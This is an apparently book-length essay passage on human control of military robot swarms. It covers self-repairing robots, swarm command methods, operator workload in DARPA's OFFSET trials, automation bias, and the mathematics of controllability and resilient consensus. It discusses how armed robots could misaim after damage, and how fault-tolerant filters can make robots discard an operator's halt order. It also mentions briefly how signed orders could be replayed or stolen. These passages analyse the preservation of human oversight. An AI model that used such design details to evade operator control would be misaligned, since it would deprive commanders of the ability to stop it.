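A robot with a broken leg may still be able to walk if it changes its gait. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the measurement. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different tilts, so that the result would rule some of them out. After sixteen movements, it used the best model to plan a gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

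In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret did most of the computing before the robot was damaged. A computer spent about two weeks simulating an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 ways of walking, each with its expected speed. Some of these gaits hardly used one of the legs. When the real robot slowed down after damage, it tried a promising stored gait, measured its speed, and updated the expected speeds of similar gaits. In each of five conditions, which included broken and missing legs, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked, and it did not have to identify the fault.

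Engineers could in principle play back all 13,000 of the 2015 robot's stored gaits before sending it out, although they would not know which one it would use after being damaged in a particular way. They could not list in advance every gait that the 2006 robot might plan from a revised model of its body. However, a person could inspect that model, whereas the 2015 robot could recover without identifying what had broken.

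More recent work has made the first step easier. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson had a robot learn the shape and movement of its body from ordinary video, notice when the body no longer matched, and adjust. Engineers also train walking robots in simulations that vary weight, friction and motor strength, so the controller can handle moderate damage without a separate diagnosis. These are mostly laboratory results with unarmed machines.

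Aircraft are further along. In a 2008 DARPA-sponsored test flight, control software from the American company Rockwell Collins landed a small unmanned model of an F/A-18 fighter after experimenters ejected about 60 per cent of one wing. Many drones with six or eight rotors can already stay in the air after losing a motor, because the others have spare thrust. On the ground, DARPA's off-road navigation programme, PerceptOR, planned trials in 2003 with failed sensors and limited communications, both of which are likely in combat.

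None of these methods restores what the robot has lost. A robot with no working camera still cannot see, and a limping robot uses more energy and arrives later. The software also recovers only the abilities its designers programmed it to measure, which for Cully and colleagues was walking speed. Suppose an armed robot also measures only walking speed, and the blast that broke its leg twisted its gun mount by 10 degrees. Within two minutes it is walking well again, but it still calculates the gun's permitted field of fire from the old mounting angle. At 500 metres, this moves the edge of that field by about 88 metres. The safest rule would keep the gun locked until the robot has checked both its aim and its walk, though an army short of guns may not want that rule.

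### Spare parts and energy

Robots that physically repair one another are the furthest from military use. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder et al., 2025) describes robots built from motorised bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. The bars crawled, joined into flat shapes and then formed three-dimensional ones. The resulting robots could add bars from their surroundings or from other robots and shed broken ones. The paper compares this to an animal taking in material and using it to grow. A four-sided robot moved downhill about two-thirds faster when it picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick. But the robots could use only bars of the same design, and they could not make bars, motors or batteries.

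Military engineers have made robots service other robots under prepared conditions. In 2007 DARPA's Orbital Express mission put two satellites into orbit, and one refuelled the other and used a robotic arm to install a battery in it. Engineers had designed both satellites with matching connectors for this. Commercial drone stations can also swap a drone's battery automatically. Replacing a known part in a known position is much easier than pulling a bent gun out of a wreck in the rain, and no army is known to have armed robots that do such salvage work in combat.

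The gain from swapping parts depends on which parts fail. Suppose each of the twenty valley robots needs one working gun and one working motor. Five lose their guns and five others lose their motors. Without swaps, ten robots still work. With swaps, the group has fifteen guns and fifteen motors, enough for fifteen working robots. But if ten motors fail and every gun is intact, swapping doesn't help, because only ten motors still work. The scarcest part limits how many robots can work, so an army estimating how long a group can last has to count spare parts as well as robots.

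Energy is usually the tighter limit. Suppose each valley robot carries 10 kilowatt-hours and uses 100 watts while it watches, plus another 2 kilowatts while it drives. Three days of watching take 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which leaves enough for 84 minutes of driving. Every move to cover for a lost neighbour uses some of those 84 minutes. In the early 2000s, DARPA asked designers in its Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle programme for vehicles that could operate for 14 days and travel 450 kilometres between supplies. Even a robot that met this target would depend on people, or on machines that people supply, from the fifteenth day.

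### How each kind of repair affects control

Closing a gap in the group mainly affects how well the operator can direct the robots and predict what they will do. Robot 12 may take over a task she gave to robot 3 and do it in a place she did not choose. She can keep more control if she gives restrictions to the whole group and the software applies them to every replacement, so that "no guns on the farm track" binds whichever robot moves there. Closing a gap can also help her stop the group if it restores the route that carries her order.

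A robot that adapts to its own damage has less effect on the other robots. The operator can still send it to the same place and call it back, but she may be wrong about its speed, its aim or the distance it needs to stop. Reporting the damage and rechecking the robot's limits would solve much of this problem. But a robot that recovers without diagnosing the fault can report little about it, and an operator who reads "mobility restored" may reasonably assume that everything else works too.

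Physical repair makes it harder to trace a robot's acts to a responsible person. In the ambulance case, investigators would need to know who approved the borrowed camera, whether it was already faulty, and whether anyone had tested it with robot 12's software. They could learn some of this from serial numbers and a record of every swap, provided the record is not destroyed with the robot. Spare parts also let a group operate longer before it wears out. Without spares or recharging, the valley robots stop working within days even if every stop order fails. If a supply vehicle brings new batteries every second night, the operator has to stop the vehicle as well.

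## How one operator commands and watches many robots

The officer in charge of the valley robots can contact all twenty from six in the morning until noon. She can't drive them all or watch twenty camera feeds at once, so she gives orders to the group and uses a map to judge whether it is doing what she meant.

### Four ways to steer a group

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) sorts the ways of steering a robot group into four kinds. The operator can choose a prepared tactic, change a parameter, drive a leader robot, or place virtual objects that the robots respond to.

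Suppose the officer wants to close the northern road. If her robots have prepared tactics, she picks "block road" from a menu and marks the road on a map. Each robot already stores a program for this tactic, so the order is short and gets through even on a poor link. The robots then work out positions and routes among themselves. Usually, when this goes wrong, the officer has misjudged where the robots are or what the tactic will do on this ground, and they correctly carry out the wrong tactic. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a scattered swarm either to spread out or to gather, aiming to cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. With practice, their share of correct choices rose from about 60 to 80 per cent over fifty trials.

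Changing a parameter means altering a number in the rules that every robot follows. If the twenty robots are spaced 50 metres apart in a line, increasing the spacing to 100 metres stretches the line from 950 metres to 1,900. But if their radios reach only 80 metres, the same change cuts every link in the group. Behaviour can also change abruptly at a particular value, which the operator may not know. One simple set of flocking rules can produce either a travelling flock or a rotating ring, depending on the parameters and the starting positions. Engineers therefore set most parameters before the mission. In one simulated system that Kolling and colleagues describe, the operator could mark areas as likely to contain targets, but each drone had a "conformity" setting that determined whether it acted on these markings. The system's developers reported no trials with human operators.

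A leader robot receives the operator's input directly and influences the others through the group's own network. The officer drives one robot north with a joystick, its neighbours follow it, and their neighbours follow them. She needs a fast radio link, because she has to see the effect of each movement before she makes the next, and more training than she would need to send occasional orders. This method typically fails when the leader drives off faster than the others can follow and reaches the road alone. In experiments, operators steered better when the other robots could recognise the leader and copy its heading than when the leader only shifted the average heading around it, although the averaging method coped better with large sensor errors. How far a leader's influence reaches also depends on how the robots are linked, which damage can change.

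Part of the steering can be automated. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 participants that compared remote control with steering through a helper robot, an idea borrowed from shepherding. On a 21-point scale, participants rated their workload at 9.66 on average with the helper and 11.87 with remote control.

Finally, the officer can place a virtual attractor on the northern road and a virtual barrier around a farm. Robots that sense or receive these marks move towards the attractor and keep away from the barrier until she removes them. In simulations, operators have influenced up to 50,000 robots with such marks. However, marks can conflict. If a long barrier lies between a robot and the attractor, the robot may drive to the point on the barrier nearest the road and stay there, because moving sideways would take it further from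 the attractor. Kolling and colleagues report that untrained operators did better when choosing tactics than when placing beacons, with the same set of behaviours available in both cases.

### When an order makes things worse

Robots that coordinate with one another need time to settle after an order, and a second order that arrives too early can do more harm than no order. This makes it risky for operators to correct a group as soon as they see it doing something wrong, as they will usually want to do. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the group alone for a while "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly split apart. If the operator keeps telling it to rejoin, it may break into more pieces.

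The three drones with the averaging rule show how this can happen. Suppose they are drifting away from the flock, and the operator orders them to rejoin it by turning due east (90 degrees). Their compasses are poor, so A turns to 60 degrees, B to 90 and C to 120. Averaging again halves the differences between their headings at each step, here once a second, and soon all three fly east. If they fly at 10 metres per second, A and C each end up about 10 metres further sideways from B than they started.

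If the operator repeats the order every second, each drone drops the heading it has begun to agree on and turns back to what its own compass shows as east. A and C then move 5 metres further from B every second. If they started 20 metres from B and the drones can see one another up to 40 metres away, A and C lose sight of B within five seconds. They then have no neighbours to average headings with, and the group that had split in two is in four pieces. If the operator had given the order only once, or not at all, the three drones would have ended up flying as one group.

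Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, based an experiment on a similar mechanism. Each of 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets, and a target counted only when at least six robots detected it together. Each robot's heading differed from the ordered one by a random amount, and the robot corrected it by averaging with its neighbours' headings every two seconds. Participants did the task once without communication delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted the robots' positions.

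| Condition | Targets found | Heading orders | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

The last column measures how well connected the swarm was, with zero meaning that it had split. With the delay, participants waited to see what an order did before giving another. The swarm held together better, but they found fewer targets, so waiting alone didn't make them more successful. With the predictive display, they gave about a third fewer orders than they did without delay, kept the swarm better connected, and found nearly as many targets. The experiment didn't set how many orders participants gave, so it can't separate the effect of giving fewer orders from the other effects of delay. The results are consistent with neglect benevolence but don't measure how large the benefit is.

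*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved mathematically that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the robots' movements follow comparatively simple equations, and gave a method for calculating the best moment for an order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants had to switch a swarm from one formation to another. With experience, they learned to give the order close to the best moment, and they did better when the display showed how close the robots were to agreeing with one another.

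Too much steering can also hurt a swarm's performance when timing is not the issue. *Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) found that simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open terrain, while the operators adapted better among obstacles. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) found that a swarm searching a cluttered area needed some human influence, but performed worse when that influence passed a certain point. An officer therefore can't increase her control just by giving more orders. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be a poor choice for missions that require constant control or decisions at short notice, which would rule out many military uses.

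### How many robots one person can handle

The standard estimate of how many robots one operator can control is called fan-out. It is calculated from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions.

Robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a valley robot works acceptably alone for 300 seconds and the officer needs 30 seconds to instruct it, she can handle 300/30 + 1 = 11 robots. While one robot works alone, she has just enough time to instruct the other ten.

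The formula assumes that the operator can attend to the robots in turn. If shelling starts and all eleven need her at the same moment, the last one waits 300 seconds. If every robot must have new instructions within a minute, she can serve only two in time. Robots that cooperate are especially likely to need attention together, because the loss of one affects all those that relied on it. Cooperation can also make each robot take more of her time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and straighten it.

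Commanding groups instead of single robots reduces the operator's workload. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, her workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if her controls act on the whole group. In practice, she will often have to divide the swarm. Kolling and colleagues think the fan-out formula then applies to the subgroups, as long as they work independently. The officer would count four squads instead of twenty robots. If the squads get in one another's way, her effort grows faster than the number of squads.

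Neglect benevolence also complicates the fan-out formula, in which a robot's performance declines steadily without an operator's attention. When a flock is left alone, its performance may improve for a time before it declines.

Self-repair raises the estimate by lengthening the neglect time. If the valley robots can close gaps by themselves and work acceptably for 900 seconds, the formula gives 31 robots instead of 11. But the officer would then attend to each robot only once every fifteen and a half minutes. Fan-out measures how many robots she can keep working, and as it rises, she may know less about what each one is doing.

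### The OFFSET trials

The best field evidence comes from Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that began in 2017. It aimed to let small infantry units use large groups of drones and ground robots in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a swarm and a way for one person to command it. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last exercise, held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, where the two teams together had more than 300 vehicles.

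In that exercise, in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues on the Northrop Grumman team had one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. An earlier project had needed two people for fifty drones. One user could control so many only because the user did not command them one at a time. If each vehicle had needed 30 seconds of attention, then by the fan-out formula every vehicle would have had to work alone for more than 86 minutes. Drones in the other team's swarm could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before they needed a new battery.

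The Raytheon BBN team had hoped for 250 vehicles but ended up with 183. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how the fleet surveyed a building when the team's commander ordered it. Four drones were assigned to photograph the walls and a fifth to photograph the roof. Software picked the nearest free drones with suitable cameras unless the commander named particular ones. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height, between 25 and 50 metres in the final exercise, and planned its own route using a partly random method. If other vehicles blocked its way, it hovered and planned again, which used up its battery.

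The commander decided which building to survey and when, and could leave the choice of drone, height and route to software. Delegating those choices hardly matters when the drones are photographing a wall, but if they carried bombs, the route could determine whose house a damaged drone fell on.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of the Raytheon BBN team's two commanders. They worked in virtual reality, where the mock town was laid out like a model on a table, and usually gave orders to groups of robots. Sensors recorded signs of mental effort, speech, noise and physical activity, and an algorithm combined these with a model of visual workload to estimate overall workload. It classified 3.2 per cent of its 12,181 estimates as overload, which would come to about six minutes in a three-hour shift if the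 estimates were evenly spaced. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", which seems right for the job they tested. Their two commanders were trained members of the team that developed the swarm, so the result is weaker evidence of how an ordinary soldier would do after a short course. The commanders worked in a command post near the exercise area, and the designers assumed a reliable, fast link to it, although buildings sometimes cut off individual vehicles. One person did not run everything, since other team members changed the drones' batteries by hand.

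The exercise also made targets easy to recognise. Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, stood for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, so neither the robots nor the commander had to tell a fighter from a civilian by appearance. Some tags had radio transmitters that could put a robot out of action until it visited a "medic". The workload figures also don't measure how much the commanders knew about what their robots were doing. A low workload can mean that an operator has everything under control, or that software makes most of the decisions and she is following few of them. Several robots may well run into trouble during the six minutes of overload, even though that is a small part of three hours.

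### Watching a group that shrinks

The number of robots an operator watches changes during a mission, especially in combat. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people. Thirty-four online volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

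In one study, 16 volunteers watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with people who had been watching the same number all along, they tended to report an equal or higher workload when the number had just fallen by two, and an equal or lower one when it had just risen by two. For example, watching ten drones tended to feel like more work after watching twelve than after watching eight. Small changes had little effect on how often the volunteers named the right colour.

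In the other study, 18 volunteers saw between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. The workload pattern reappeared for changes of four, though less clearly for decreases, and disappeared for larger changes. Instead, the volunteers were less accurate after a jump of eight drones than when the number had stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large change makes people mentally start over.

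They suggest that designers add robots gradually, and perhaps make a large change on purpose to clear the leftover strain. An army can add robots gradually when it sends reinforcements. It has less control over losses, which may come one or two at a time, and workload stayed raised after losses of that size. A self-repairing group could make this worse because the surviving robots also change places, though nobody in this experiment had to follow such a change.

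Hunt and colleagues call their results for small changes modest. Seven-second clips can't show how strain builds up over a six-hour watch. The volunteers were also not trained operators, and they only monitored the drones, whereas a real operator would leave most monitoring to software and spend her time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The study is a reason to test trained operators on longer missions with realistic losses, but an army can't yet use it to work out how many losses an operator can cope with.

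### Trusting the machine's advice

An operator who can't watch every robot has to rely on software, which might show her a truck, classify it as military and propose an attack for her to approve or refuse. The greater worry for human control is that people trust such advice too much, though they can also trust it too little. Verbruggen adds that supervising machines is less tiring than driving them but more boring, and that an operator whose attention has drifted needs time to understand an emergency before she can take over.

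An operator can learn from experience to stop checking. Suppose the software proposes 40 attacks in a week and is right about 38. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes the operator 20 minutes and catches two mistakes at best. If she approves everything, she is right 95 per cent of the time and may never hear about the two mistakes.

A mistake of this kind killed both men aboard a British Tornado jet in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot it down over the border between Iraq and Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

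More recent experiments suggest that people defer even to poor advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave volunteers control of a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers designed the task to leave people unsure, and trained operators with a clear camera picture might change their minds less often. But an operator watching many robots will often be unsure too.

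Training may help, though perhaps not if it is brief. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from a person and some with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a new system could therefore make an operator more confident in its advice without making her better at spotting its mistakes. The participants came from the general public, so armies would have to test this on their own operators.

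### Whose intention a tactic carries out

Prepared tactics are the most practical of the four command methods, and Verbruggen expects armies to use them most. DARPA presented OFFSET's tactics as a way to turn a commander's intent into algorithms that robots can carry out. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. Verbruggen objects that such playbooks reflect their designers' intentions, and that an operator has little room to adapt if the situation changes.

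For example, the officer who orders "block road" wants to turn trucks back, but the engineers who wrote the tactic assumed a battle, so a robot fires one warning shot and then shoots at any vehicle that comes within 300 metres. Both would describe the purpose as closing the road, and on most days nobody would notice the difference. But if a driver with a broken windscreen doesn't see the warning shot and keeps going, the robot will shoot at someone the officer only wanted to turn back. Even the designers may not fully know what they have written, because programmers usually develop swarm behaviour by making small changes and running it again until the group does what they want, as Verbruggen explains.

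Human soldiers also carry out drills that other people wrote, and commanders don't regard this as a loss of control. Drills save time because everyone knows what they involve. But a sergeant who sees that a drill doesn't fit the situation can ask what the officer wants, or work it out from the purpose of the mission. A robot can do this only in situations where somebody has programmed it to stop and ask.

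The designs used in OFFSET partly answer Verbruggen's objection. Taranta and colleagues built their system so that operators could assemble tactics without programming robots, and the Raytheon BBN team could run a whole mission plan in simulation and revise it before take-off. An officer who has composed "block road" herself, set the distance at which robots may fire and watched it run twenty times has put much of her own intention into it, but an officer who picks it from a menu for the first time under fire is mostly relying on its designers. Armies can influence this through training time and the settings they let officers change. They will find it harder to rehearse every condition the group may be in. An officer who has practised "block road" with twenty robots, for example, may never have seen it run with eleven.

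## Whether a group that survives damage is harder to steer

When an officer steers a group through a leader robot, her influence spreads along the links between the robots. The group also depends on these links to survive damage, because a group with many links still has routes left when a robot or a radio fails. Several mathematical papers conclude that the networks that survive damage best are also the hardest to control. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns a much finer kind of control than an officer usually needs.

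### A model of robots that copy their neighbours

In the standard model, each robot has one value, such as its speed or its position along a road, and keeps moving that value towards its neighbours' values. Leader robots do the same but also take input from outside. One equation describes the whole group:

dx/dt = −Lx + Bu

Here x lists the robots' current values, t is time, and dx/dt lists how fast those values are changing. L, the Laplacian, is a square table of the links between robots. Its diagonal gives each robot's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for two robots that exchange messages and 0 for two that do not. If some links have more influence than others, each link counts by its strength instead of as 1. The list u contains the outside inputs, one per leader, and B is a table of ones and zeros that assigns each input to its leader.

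For example, suppose robot 2 is 4 metres along a road and its two neighbours are at 0 and 10 metres. It moves at (0 − 4) + (10 − 4) = 2 metres per second. If robot 2 is a leader, the operator can hold it in place with an input of −2.

A group is controllable if suitable inputs can take the robots from zero to any chosen set of values in a finite time. The values may differ from robot to robot, such as 3, 8, 1, 0 and 5 for a group of five. Controllability is therefore a very demanding standard for directing a group. It does not cover foreseeing what the group will do, stopping it or tracing responsibility for its actions.

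The Kirchhoff index measures robustness:

Kirchhoff index = N × (1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃ + … + 1/λ_N)

N is the number of robots, and λ₂ to λ_N are the positive eigenvalues of L. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement among the robots dies away, so patterns that die away slowly add most to the index. A lower index means a more robust group, and the index falls as robots gain more and shorter routes to one another. The index also measures sensitivity to noise. If random errors keep disturbing every robot, the index divided by 2N² gives the average squared distance of the robots' values from the group's mean.

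*Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks* (Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to compare the most robust networks with the most controllable ones. It counts a group as controllable only if its leaders can steer it whatever the strengths of the links, because engineers rarely know those strengths exactly. One comparison looks at networks of 21 robots in which the two most distant members are five links apart. The most robust of these has an index of about 45 and needs 15 or 16 leaders. Another design of the same size needs only four leaders but is less robust, with an index of about 91. The paper leaves open whether some other four-leader design would be more robust.

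### Five robots

A group of five is small enough to check by hand. The table gives the index for five networks with links of equal strength, and the fewest leaders needed to make each network controllable by the same strict standard.

| Network | Kirchhoff index | Leaders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20 | 1 |
| Star (four robots linked only to a central one) | 16 | 3 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 |
| Chain of four, plus a fifth robot linked to all | 7 | 2 |
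| Fully connected | 4 | 4 |

In the chain, the positive eigenvalues are about 0.38, 1.38, 2.62 and 3.62. Their reciprocals add up to 4, and multiplying that by the number of robots, five, gives an index of 20. In the fully connected group, all four positive eigenvalues are 5, so the index is 5 × 4/5 = 4. By the noise formula, random errors cause five times as much scatter in the chain as in the fully connected group, 0.4 compared with 0.08.

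One leader at the end of the chain is enough because its input reaches the other robots one after another. The operator can give each of them a different value by varying the input over time. This does not work in the fully connected group. Suppose robots 4 and 5 are both followers. They receive values from the same three other robots and from each other, so the leaders affect both equally. The difference between their values shrinks at five times its current size per second, and no input can change that. The operator therefore has to make at least four of the five robots leaders.

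The extremes in the table support the trade-off, but the middle rows show that greater robustness does not always require more leaders. The star is less robust than the ring but needs more leaders. The chain of four with a well-connected fifth robot is more robust than the ring but needs the same number. A group is hard to steer in this sense when some robots have interchangeable places in the network. Dense networks often have many such places, but so does the sparse star, where the outer robots receive signals only from the central robot.

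The choice of leader also matters. If the middle robot of the five-robot chain leads, the two halves mirror each other and the operator cannot steer them to separate values. Damage can create this situation. In a chain of six with equal links, the operator can steer all the other robots to separate values through the third. If a shell destroys the sixth robot, the third becomes the middle robot in a chain of five, and the operator loses that ability even though the leader and all its links still work.

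### Control that costs too much

Abbas and colleagues' strict standard makes the fully connected group look harder to control than it might be. If its links differ in strength, a single leader is enough in principle for almost any set of strengths. But if the differences are small, the operator can hardly use them to steer the followers separately. Suppose two followers at the same spot respond to a leader with strengths of 1 and 1.01. A leader 10 metres away pulls them towards it at 10 and 10.1 metres per second, so they separate at only 10 centimetres per second as they move. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that even when an input could produce the desired state, it may need more energy than anyone can supply.

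Pasqualetti, Favaretto and colleagues (2018), in *Fragility and Controllability Tradeoff in Complex Networks*, measured control by this energy, which means the squared input added up over time and not the charge in a battery. They called a network fragile if a small change in the strengths of its links could make it unstable, so that small disturbances grow instead of dying away. If r is the size of the smallest such change, their bound for networks whose links work equally in both directions implies that

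average energy ≥ 2r × number of robots / number of leaders

where the average covers all the directions in which the group's values could change by one unit. With 20 robots, one leader and an r of 0.5, the average is at least 20 units. Four leaders reduce this minimum to 5, and doubling r to make the group less fragile raises it to 40 with one leader. The most difficult directions can cost far more than the average, because the energy they need can grow exponentially as the share of leaders falls.

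Pasqualetti and colleagues measure robustness differently from Abbas and colleagues, so this result does not confirm the earlier one. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that an undisturbed network always returns to zero. Robots that only copy one another do not, because once they all agree on 7, they stay there. Adding a weak pull of 0.1 towards zero, as Pasqualetti and colleagues did in one simulation, makes the model meet this assumption. But r is then 0.1 for both the chain and the fully connected group, so they are equally robust by this measure, whereas their Kirchhoff indices are 20 and 4. The energy result therefore gives a separate reason why a few leaders may struggle to control a large group, but it does not show that adding links makes control harder.

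### One order for everyone

An officer will more often want all five robots to halt than to move at five unrelated speeds. In this model, halting means that every speed goes to zero, and this takes only one leader that holds its speed at zero and ignores its neighbours. *Robustness of Leader-Follower Networked Dynamical Systems* (Pirani, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2016) describes the underlying result that if a route connects every follower to the leader, all of them end up at the leader's value. This holds in a chain, a ring or a fully connected group.

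Interchangeable followers were the obstacle to fine control, but they do no harm here because the officer wants them all to do the same thing. The order also spreads faster through the fully connected group than through a chain with the leader at one end. The slowest-shrinking part of the followers' error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second in the connected group, against about 0.12 per second in the chain. If all the followers start at the same speed, those in the connected group slow to 1 per cent of it in 4.6 seconds, while the last robot in the chain takes about 40 seconds.

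The fully connected group is fast because its leader reaches every follower directly, not because the followers are linked to one another. Pirani and colleagues prove that if every follower hears exactly one leader, the slowest rate is 1 however the followers connect to one another, so a star with its leader at the centre is just as fast as the fully connected group. Even in the chain, moving the leader from the end to the middle raises the slowest rate from 0.12 to 0.38. But with the leader in the middle, the operator can no longer steer all the robots separately, so the best place for a leader depends on which kind of order she expects to give.

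Damage strengthens the case for more links. If a shell destroys robot 2 in a chain led by robot 1, the order to halt never reaches robots 3, 4 and 5. In the fully connected group, if the leader survives, every surviving follower still receives the order. For shared orders, a group that withstands damage better is usually also easier to control.

Dense groups tolerate less delay in the version of the model where every robot acts on outdated values, including its own. The robots keep correcting errors that they have already corrected, and beyond a certain delay their values swing more and more widely. With one leader, the formula that Pirani and colleagues use puts this limit at about 0.31 seconds for the fully connected group and 0.44 seconds for the chain led from its end. If each robot knows its own value at once, which is usually realistic for speed, delay in hearing from the others slows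 the group's response but cannot make the group unstable.

### Groups that ignore extreme values

So far every robot has trusted what its neighbours report. In a war, an enemy might capture a robot and use it to mislead the others, or a damaged sensor might mislead them by accident. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies how the healthy members of a group can still agree when they do not know which members are faulty. The aim is for the healthy robots to reach a common value while staying within the range of their starting values. One example is a flock of robots that a malicious member should not be able to pull in arbitrary directions.

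In their method, each robot filters the values it receives from its neighbours before averaging them. Engineers set F to the largest number of faulty neighbours they expect any robot to have. The robot discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It also discards the F lowest of the values below its own, with the same exception. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

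Suppose five fully connected robots are driving at 4 metres per second, and the operator makes one of them a leader with a speed of zero. Without the filter, each follower averages one 0 and four 4s and slows to 3.2, then to 2.56 at the next step, and so on towards a halt. With the filter and F = 1, each follower discards the 0 at every step, averages the four 4s and stays at 4, however long the leader repeats its value.

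The filter has worked as its designers intended. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) defines a non-cooperative robot as one that sends values it did not compute using the group's rule. Both a captured robot and one under an operator's command fit this definition. In *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, Usevitch and Panagou (2018) proved that an operator needs at least F + 1 leaders to bring such a group to any value she chooses. With two leaders at zero in the example, each follower discards only one zero, so it slows to 3, then to 2.25, and eventually halts.

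More leaders are necessary but may not be enough, because the filter also needs a dense network. In a chain with F = 1, the robot at the end discards the only value it receives and never changes. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, a 2012 paper, describes a fairly dense group that can still get stuck. The group has two well-connected halves, and each robot has one link to the other half. If one half drives at 2 metres per second and the other at 6, every robot discards the single value from the other side, so the halves never agree even though no robot is faulty.

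To rule out such deadlocks, engineers can require that in any two separate sets of robots, at least one robot has 2F + 1 neighbours outside its own set. Five fully connected robots meet this condition for F = 1. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that the condition is hard to check in larger groups. Twenty robots can form about 1.7 billion pairs of separate sets, and the result may change whenever a robot moves or breaks down. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a controller that keeps moving robots connected well enough for followers to track their leaders. But a robot that must preserve its links cannot always go where the officer wants it.

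Even when that condition is met, the leaders must also be in the right positions, since F + 1 leaders in a dense network may still have too few direct links to the followers. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) reports simulations of networks too sparse for the usual guarantees. No followers tracked the leaders with either of two existing filters, whereas three did with a newer method. This is useful progress, but an operator who orders a halt needs the other followers to stop too.

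### Getting an order past the filter

The conflict between the filter and the operator depends on a design choice. In Usevitch and Panagou's model, the robots have no information about which of their neighbours are leaders, so they treat an order like any other value. An army could build its robots to treat orders differently, in at least three ways.

The group could authenticate orders with digital signatures. The operator's console signs each order with a secret key, and the robots check it with a matching public key. A captured robot can pass on an order but cannot forge a new one, so the others can safely exempt signed orders from the filter and keep it for ordinary values. The robots must also check a serial number or time in each order, or an enemy could record an order to advance and resend it later. A replacement computer needs the right public key before it can verify orders. Signatures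 also concentrate the risk, because an enemy who steals the secret key can command all the robots, whereas one who captures a single robot in a group with a filter gains little. Requiring signatures from two officers would reduce this danger but slow down urgent orders.

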